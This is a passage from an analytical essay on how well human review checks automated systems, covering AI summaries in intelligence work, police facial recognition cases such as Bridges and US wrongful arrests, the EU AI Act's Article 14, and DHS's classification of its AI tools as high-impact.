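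Model-written summaries weaken the argument that unread messages involve little intrusion. A government could say that no person had read the originals, but an analyst who reads in a summary that someone is pregnant or planning to leave a spouse has learned that private fact without opening the message. A message should therefore count as examined once a model's summary of it reaches a person. Otherwise, a service could avoid the rules for most of its reading by having a model read the messages first.

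The timing of the justification also matters. GCHQ's analysts had to justify access before they opened a message. If they have already read a summary, they write the justification after learning what they wanted to know. If a model also drafts the justification, inspectors who praise its quality may be crediting analysts with the model's work. To keep the safeguard useful, a service would have to require analysts to write their own reasons before they see a summary.

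A reviewer who sees only a summary can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it is accurate. Suppose a football fan tells a friend in a message that he'll "murder" the referee on Saturday. A summary might report a threat to kill an official at a public event. An analyst who read the original and the messages around it would probably recognise the joke, but the summary leaves out the information needed to catch the error. In the earlier arithmetic, the reviewer's factor falls towards 1, so approval adds little.

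Under the British rule, an intelligence report may use a communication only if an analyst has viewed it. This could prevent many of these mistakes, provided that "viewed" means reading the original in context. For a foreign-language message, this may require someone who knows the language, since a second machine translation could repeat the first one's error. Analysts would also need to know which passages the model had relied on. The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect a fluent account of the model's reasoning to help as much as the passages themselves.

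Inspectors would need a fuller log than the Swedish one, because a record of the analyst's search terms doesn't show what a model selected or left out. The log would have to include the analyst's request, the version of the model, the material it received and the answer it gave. Inspectors could then compare the answer with the originals and rerun the request, although the wording may differ each time. This would partly provide the independent control of algorithms that the German court wanted, even if nobody could fully explain how the model works internally.

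IPCO has begun to prepare for such inspections. In 2024 it defined which uses of AI fall within its oversight, and its inspectors now use a framework to identify them. If a model in one of these systems mistakenly summarises a threatening message as harmless, the analyst may never open the original, and the rule about viewing messages before reporting them won't apply. Inspectors can find such errors only by testing the model on messages it marked as ones to ignore.

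## Police facial recognition and the officer who confirms the match

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after facial recognition picked them out, even though human review should work better for face matches than for risk profiles. An officer checking a face match can compare the two photographs directly and decide whether they show the same person, whereas an analyst reading a model's summary of a message doesn't see the evidence itself. A face match, like other list matches, also has a correct answer that someone can often find out later.

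### Scanning a crowd and searching a database

In live facial recognition, cameras film people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In a retrospective search, an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and looks for similar faces in a database of photographs.

The English Court of Appeal explained how the software works in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The software finds each face in a picture, measures the features and expresses them as numbers. It compares two sets of numbers to produce a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer generally suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police change it. A low threshold produces more false alarms, while a high one misses more of the people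 the police want.

The size of the list also matters, because the software applies the threshold to every comparison. Suppose one in ten million comparisons between different people scores above the threshold. Scanning 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 800 takes 40 million comparisons and produces about four false alerts. Searching for one suspect in a database of 30 million photographs produces about three false candidates. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent.

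The next step also differs. After a live alert, the person is still nearby, so officers can ask for a name and identity documents, which give them information beyond the camera image. After a database search, the candidate may live hundreds of miles away, and an investigator can apply for an arrest warrant without meeting them.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. When the software found a possible match, the police officer operating the system compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph. If the operator thought the images showed different people, nothing further happened. Otherwise the operator could alert nearby officers, who might speak to the person, search them or make an arrest. The system immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who didn't match.

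On 21 December 2017, the force scanned shoppers in central Cardiff for eight hours and got ten possible matches. Eight were correct and led to two arrests. Two were wrong, and officers took no action on one of them. That implies they intervened in the other, so the operator had apparently confirmed a false match.

### Bridges and the "human failsafe"

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he was among the people the cameras scanned that day. He challenged the force's use of the technology. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) reports that he lost in the Divisional Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. The judges held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate as a result. They did not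 accept that the scanning was disproportionate (SCL, *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate*, 2020).

The remaining ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. An earlier duty, on race, applied only to local authorities, and Parliament replaced it with a broader one after an inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found "institutional racism" in the police. An authority must take reasonable steps to learn about possible discrimination before it adopts a policy and while the policy is running. It can't delegate this work.

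Bridges argued that the police had never found out whether their software was biased. The Divisional Court had been impressed by what it called a "human failsafe". Officers never stopped anyone over a match until at least two people, including one police officer, had decided to act on it.

The Court of Appeal rejected this answer. It said the equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, so a check on individual decisions doesn't fulfil it. It added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials must warn juries about identification evidence. Finally, the human check had little to do with Bridges' complaint, because it gave the police no information about bias in the software.

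The last reason applies most widely. Suppose software produces five times as many false alerts for Black passers-by as for white ones, and operators reject 90% of false alerts in both groups. Officers will then wrongly stop far fewer people, but an innocent Black passer-by will still be five times as likely to be stopped as an innocent white one. Review would remove the disparity only if operators were better at rejecting false alerts for Black people than for white people, and nothing in the procedure makes that likely.

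The ruling has limits, though. The equality duty doesn't require an authority to reach a particular decision, so a force that tested its software and found some bias could in principle keep using it. The judges also didn't say a human check is useless for other purposes, such as preventing mistaken stops.

### Why the alerts couldn't settle the question

The police did have some statistics. An officer, Dominic Edgell, reviewed the alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018.

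| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Many of the false alerts for women came from two women on the watchlists. The software's supplier calls such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that they match many other faces. Edgell also found that 98% of the people correctly flagged, and 98.5% of those wrongly flagged, were "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

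The Court of Appeal pointed out that he didn't know who had walked past without setting off an alert. About three of the 208 people wrongly flagged were not white north Europeans. If 5% of the passers-by belonged to other groups, the system wrongly flagged people in those groups at just over a quarter of the rate for white north Europeans. If only 1% did, it wrongly flagged them at nearly one and a half times the rate for white north Europeans. The make-up of the watchlists also matters, because people are usually mistaken for others who resemble them.

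The police replied that they couldn't know who had passed because the system deletes the data of people who don't match. This protects privacy but also removes the evidence that would reveal discrimination. A force can instead test the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it knows, but South Wales Police had not done so. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive, but its witness said the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this wasn't enough to show that the software was unbiased. The judges didn't decide who was right, because it was enough for them that the police had never checked the software for bias.

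Edgell's figures also show that the operator had a much easier job than someone screening travellers for unknown terrorists. With 82 correct alerts and 208 wrong ones, a reviewer's factor of just over 2.5 would make most of the confirmed matches correct. The volunteers in the 2020 face-matching experiment had a factor of about 2.9 when they saw a "same person" label. At their error rates, an operator would have passed on about 59 correct matches and 52 wrong ones, so only about 53% would have been correct, though that is still far better than 2.5%.

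### Live scanning in London

The software seems to make far fewer false alerts now. In a London rail police trial, cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The cameras in South Wales scanned about as many faces in 2017 and 2018, and Edgell counted 208 false alerts in only part of that period. The watchlists and thresholds may have differed, so better software may not explain the whole improvement.

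The rail trial cost £320,000 and led to no arrests directly from facial recognition. The system was wrong about only one person in half a million, but hardly anyone the police wanted seems to have walked past. A good human reviewer could have prevented that mistake without making the trial any more useful. Scanning everyone who passes is hard to justify as proportionate when it finds nobody the police want.

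The Metropolitan Police had more success in Croydon, in south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures during a six-month pilot, and that police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, received a two-year prison sentence. Staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers on the ground approached people the system flagged. But the arrest total doesn't show how many people officers stopped by mistake or how often the remote staff rejected an alert.

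The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, urged the force to stop until Parliament passes a law on the technology. It also cited the case of a man police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

UK law gives police a reason to have an officer confirm face matches. If the officer meaningfully reviews a match, the restriction on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data does not apply. But Bridges remains the stronger reason for forces to test the software itself.

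### Sixteen wrongful arrests

The best-documented failures come from retrospective searches in the United States. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people whom police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after an incorrect result. The list doesn't include the plaintiff in the Kentucky case discussed below or a man called "Nick", who bring the total to at least 16. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) traces Nick's arrest to an investigation by the Jacksonville sheriff's officers.

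The real number is probably higher, since a person can be arrested and released without learning that software suggested their name. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to correct arrests. The cases are more useful as evidence of how officers check a match and what can happen when they check it poorly.

In several cases, officers overlooked differences they could have seen. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

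At least four people lived far from the crime, and police appear not to have checked whether they could have been there. One was Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida. The software had flagged him as the man who tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side of his lawsuit, says police let the system "stand in for an investigation".

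Sometimes the suspect was the only person who compared the faces carefully. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020, held him overnight, and then showed him two images from a boutique's security footage. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) quotes him as replying, "No, this is not me."

### How a guess starts to look like evidence

The arrest of Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, shows how people can lose track of where a match came from as they pass it on. Someone had impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

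The investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county's case. To those officers, the software's suggestion could easily have looked like an identification by a person, supported by another police investigation, even though all three cases depended on the same search.

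Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland. Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and police never investigated the payee named on one of the fraudulent cheques. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

In at least seven of the cases on the ACLU's list, police put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and asked a witness to choose. The software had selected that candidate for looking like the culprit. If the other photographs show people who look less like the culprit, a witness with a good memory may well choose the candidate, even if that person is innocent. The witness's choice therefore may not independently confirm the match, even though the witness saw the culprit and knows nothing about the software.

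Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an innocent suspect whom police had found in some other way 6% of the time. The witness's choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, which raises a 50% chance of guilt to about 91%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the same 50% chance to 60%. Police who treat the two line-ups as equally strong evidence will be far too confident that the lookalike is guilty.

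A detective who compares the two photographs has the same problem. The software has already found that the faces are similar, so noticing the similarity again adds little. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as fingerprints or where the candidate was on the day of the crime, tests the match much better.

### The Kentucky ruling and the rules on arrests

In early November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 when he showed he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to a Reuters report relayed by ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

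The judge also denied the detective, Ryan Kilmer, qualified immunity at this stage of the case. Qualified immunity protects US officials from claims for damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. But the ruling means that a detective who relies only on a match may have to defend that choice personally. Fear of blame usually encourages reviewers to agree with the machine, but this risk gives officers a reason to doubt it.

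An arrest warrant is supposed to add another human check, since a judicial officer has to approve it. Meredith found "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained one if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Police in the Kimberlee Williams case also didn't tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant. A judicial officer can question a match only if the application discloses the match and how the police checked it.

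According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department in Florence, Kentucky, already allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads. Many departments have similar rules, but Yu and Wessler argue that officers still make the same mistakes. One weakness of these rules is that they don't specify what turns a lead into sufficient evidence. An officer can comply by arranging a line-up, even though it may only repeat the software's finding.

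The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit bars Detroit police from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in state law, and ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition.

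A ban prevents these wrongful arrests but also gives up the correct leads. Detroit's approach keeps the leads, but it depends on the quality of the additional evidence. An officer might add that the candidate has a conviction for a similar crime, which proves little about this one. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, such a conviction also made an innocent person look more like the robber. A better rule would require evidence that could have cleared the candidate and didn't, such as a check of their whereabouts.

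### Two people under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes remote biometric identification systems, including facial recognition, as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

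For remote biometric identification, Article 14 is stricter. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. But this requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The exception covers the authorities that are most likely to use these systems and whose mistakes can put someone in jail. It also means that proportionality can excuse the state from a safeguard, whereas in the cases about number plates and passenger data it limited what the state could do to people. An exception is much easier to justify when a second check would take too long, such as during a search for a kidnapped child, than when a detective has days to prepare a warrant.

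A country that uses the exception must still follow the rest of Article 14. Other parts of the Act forbid police from relying solely on such a system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects. They also restrict live identification in public places to certain purposes, such as finding suspects of listed serious crimes, and normally require a judge or independent authority to approve it first. London's broader use of live scanning would be hard to fit within those limits.

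The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council adopted amendments to the Act on 29 June, and they entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission had proposed postponing the rules for this type of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so police probably won't have to comply with Article 14 for another year.

The amendments also extend the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This could make it easier to run the tests that South Wales Police neglected.

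### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose reviewers with the error rates of the Maryland volunteers checked the 290 alerts from South Wales, and police acted on a match only if everyone who reviewed it confirmed it.

| Review | Correct matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
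| One person | 59 | 52 | 53% |
| Two people with independent errors | 43 | 13 | 77% |
| Two people who always agree | 59 | 52 | 53% |

Independent reviewers would remove three-quarters of the mistakes that one person lets through, though they would also reject 16 more correct matches, while reviewers who always agree with each other would remove none of those mistakes.

When two officers look at the same pair of photographs, their judgments will be partly independent, but probably far from completely so. The false matches that get past the first officer are the most convincing lookalikes, so the second officer is likely to find them convincing too. Both also know that the software ranked this face highly. If the second officer knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the pressure to agree is even greater.

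The words "separately verified" in Article 14 could help with that last problem if authorities take them to mean that neither reviewer sees the other's answer. But the Act's preamble says it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log can record that two people each clicked a button, but not whether they judged independently. Reviewers who never communicate also depend on the same photographs.

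Giving the second reviewer different evidence would help more. In live scanning, an officer on the street can see the person's height and build, look at the face from several angles and ask for identification. In a database search, the second reviewer could ignore the face and look for facts that rule the candidate out. Someone who checked only height, tattoos, pregnancy and place of residence would have found reasons to doubt at least seven of the matches on the ACLU's list.

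## United States immigration enforcement and the "high-impact" label

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has excused dozens of its AI tools from a set of federal precautions, in most cases because it considers that they only support decisions its staff make. Many of these tools belong to its agencies Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In US immigration enforcement, human review can therefore be the reason that other safeguards don't apply, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds human review to a system's other safeguards.

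### What the label requires

The precautions come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if an agency uses the output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal or other significant consequences for people's rights or safety. The memorandum largely carried over protections from the Biden administration, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026).

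An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, and monitor it once it is in use. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool has to review the assessment. The agency must also train the people who operate the tool, ensure suitable human oversight and let the public send feedback. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and had to stop using any high-impact tool that didn't meet the requirements. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

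The memorandum presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying people by their faces and tracking their location. An agency can set the presumption aside by documenting that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the agency's actions. An agency official makes this determination and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. OMB can ask for the determination, but no outside body has to agree with it.

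A tool can be high-impact under the memorandum whether or not a human oversees the decision, so having a human reviewer shouldn't be enough to avoid the label. Under the memorandum, AI can also play a part in a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The test therefore depends on how much staff rely on the output, as in SCHUFA. Because the wording is "a principal basis", an arrest can have more than one, such as an agent's own judgment and the software's output.

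### Forty-six exemptions

DHS has to publish an inventory of its AI tools. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that 51 of the active uses listed in January 2026 were high-impact, and that another 46 were presumed high-impact but then determined not to be. DHS listed 108 more as not high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that CBP and ICE together had 78 law enforcement uses, while DHS classed only 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact across the whole department.

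DHS reasoned similarly under the Biden administration's rules, which used the term "rights-impacting". According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, the department first presumed that every use of AI in immigration affected rights, then excluded some tools because a human reviewed their output.

The incentive resembles the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the result is odder because several of the precautions concern human review. When DHS avoids the label by citing its staff's role, the memorandum no longer requires it to train them to interpret that tool's output or to check how the tool performs when they use it. The people affected also lose the human review they could have requested afterwards.

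### Towers that alert border agents

CBP uses surveillance towers made by the defence company Anduril. The software looks for people, vehicles and animals in the camera images, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol AI Is Always Watching* (2024) describes a CBP slide in which a ground sensor triggers a tower, whose software then identifies, classifies and tracks the object before humans take over.

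DHS says it does not label the towers "high-impact" because the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item" it was trained to recognise. An agent who looks at the picture can presumably tell a person from a deer within seconds, so review should remove that kind of error with little effort. But being near the border isn't an offence, so even a correct alert doesn't show whether the person crossed illegally, and agents usually have to go there to find out.

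Agents also can't review what the software doesn't flag. Froude argues that a surveillance tower differs from binoculars because it selects what to flag on a border that agents can't watch in full.

### ELITE and the list of addresses

The software company Palantir made Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) for the ICE officers who arrest and deport people. The tool uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as criminal records and warrants. DHS presumed it was high-impact, then decided it was not, because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. According to the department's AI inventory entry, as summarised in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

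This sounds like clerical work, since copying addresses from warrants doesn't involve deciding whom to deport. The errors an officer can catch depend on what the officer compares each address with. Suppose the software produces 1,000 addresses, of which 20 are misread and another 100 are out of date. An officer who checks each address against the original document can correct all 20 misreadings but none of the outdated addresses. Finding those requires newer information, and without it agents may go to 100 households that have no connection to the person they want.

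ELITE is also reportedly used for more than reading documents. Froude cites reporting that ICE agents use it to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. If agents choose a neighbourhood because the map shows many targets there, they will also encounter residents who were never on the list. An officer could validate every address on the map without asking whether the neighbourhood was a fair choice. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that inventory descriptions leave questions open when they don't fully reflect what people have heard about how a tool is used in practice.

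### Mobile Fortify, which has the label

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets agents scan the face or fingerprints of someone they meet and search government databases for a match. DHS classifies it as high-impact. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

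The app sends its images to matching systems run by CBP, which also uses them to check travellers (Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*). At an airport, software can often compare a traveller with the photograph in one passport, but agents on the street may have no name to start from. In a leaked email, ICE told its officers to use the app on people they couldn't identify (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*).

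A search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 120 false candidates at the error rate in the earlier face-search example, one in ten million comparisons. Many of the images probably show the same people, and the app may be far more accurate, but EconoTimes notes that the inventory gives no performance rate. According to ICE's entry, the agency does not own, train, test or evaluate the models.

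Like an officer responding to a live alert, an agent with the app can ask the person for identification. This helps only if the agent treats the answer as possible evidence against the match. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, a coalition of groups alleges that ICE treats matches as definitive. The groups contrast this with an earlier policy under which a face match could not be the sole basis for enforcement. If the allegation is true, agents are hardly reviewing the matches.

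The label didn't delay the app's use. ICE began using it in May 2025, and in January 2026 was still working on the impact assessment, the monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum allowed this because the deadline was in April. But agents were already using the app in Operation Metro Surge, for which DHS deployed thousands of agents to Minnesota. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) call facial recognition integral to the campaign and cite the City of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests. That figure covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many arrests began with a match or how many matches were wrong.

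A separate privacy check did little to fill the gap. EPIC reports that an initial analysis found that the app needed a privacy impact assessment, but that CBP and ICE privacy officers considered the existing documents sufficient. By the June update to the inventory, ICE was answering the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but had not published any results. The label can make an agency answer questions about safeguards without requiring it to show the public that they work.

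### Does an alert decide anything?

Some arguments support the department's position. After a tower sends an alert, an agent still has to decide whether to respond, and then whether there are grounds to question or arrest the person. Border agents also respond to simple ground sensors and telephone tips, which few people would call a principal basis for an arrest. If the label covered every tool that draws an official's attention to something, agencies would spend time assessing trivial software that they could have spent assessing face recognition.

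Part of Froude's reply is that people can't disregard what a machine has told them, so its output influences whatever they do next. The face-matching experiments support this to some extent, since labels swayed volunteers' answers. But an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, and if influence alone were enough, almost any search tool could count as high-impact.

Her argument about selection is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on automation bias. If the tower flags 100 of the 1,000 people who pass, an agent who judges every alert with complete independence might approach only 20 people, but all 20 will be among the 100 the machine chose. The alert is nearly the only reason the agent went to that place, even if it plays no part in the later decision to arrest.

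The memorandum covers "decisions or actions", so sending armed agents to meet someone can count separately from the arrest. The label then depends on whether such a meeting has a significant effect. Froude thinks even an encounter can. That seems doubtful for a hiker who answers two questions and walks on, but convincing for a migrant who may be deported as a result. DHS can't know in advance which of them the tower has found, so it should judge the tool by the more serious outcome. By that standard, the towers should have the label, and so should ELITE if agents use its map to decide where to go.

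DHS could test its claim by recording how encounters begin. If 90% of encounters along a stretch of border started with a tower alert, it would be hard to deny that the alerts were a principal basis for them. If agents mostly found people in other ways and used the towers as a backup, the department would have a good case for leaving the label off. The confirmation rate wouldn't settle this, because agents could dismiss most alerts and still depend on the towers for every person they stop.

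### Changes to the inventory

In July 2026, months after the April deadline, DHS posted an updated inventory dated 12 June. The update filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), but it also moved some tools out of that category. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers and deleted the app's previously listed safeguards from the inventory. It gave no reason for the downgrade, although the memorandum generally requires agencies to publish a justification. DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, describing the database as an advanced search function.

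A number plate tool had been operational since September 2025 when ICE moved it back to the pilot stage, where the exemption for limited pilots can apply, and deleted the tool's entries on safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that the least explanation was given for the determinations that most needed it.

However, the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", a high-impact tool that rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The extra duties may have contributed to ICE's decision, but nothing published shows why ICE made it.

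Readers can't use the inventory to spot a bad classification if the tool isn't listed. Lawfare reports that ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list showed 23. According to EconoTimes, an audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses left out of public reporting without formal justification. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the January inventory contained the required information, but the office did not examine whether the tools work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

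Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reports that ICE has deployed 12 AI applications and is linking data from its investigators, its deportation officers and other agencies. Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026) describes court records from Maine that show how information about people in ICE's files can reach CBP's border screening. A border officer who sees such a record may not know how it got there, much like the detectives in the Kimberlee Williams case.

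ICE also plans to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts linking its field offices with the national centres that handle identity queries (Kimery, *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*, 2026). More analysts could check leads more carefully if they have time to look for contrary evidence and authority to reject a lead, but they could also just produce leads faster.

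Connected systems make it harder to classify tools one at a time. Suppose an agent stops someone because of a lead that combines an address from one program, a face match from another and an old border record. DHS could truthfully describe each program as playing only a supporting role, even though the agent had no other information. To avoid this, the department would have to assess everything that led to the stop together, including any information that didn't come from a machine.
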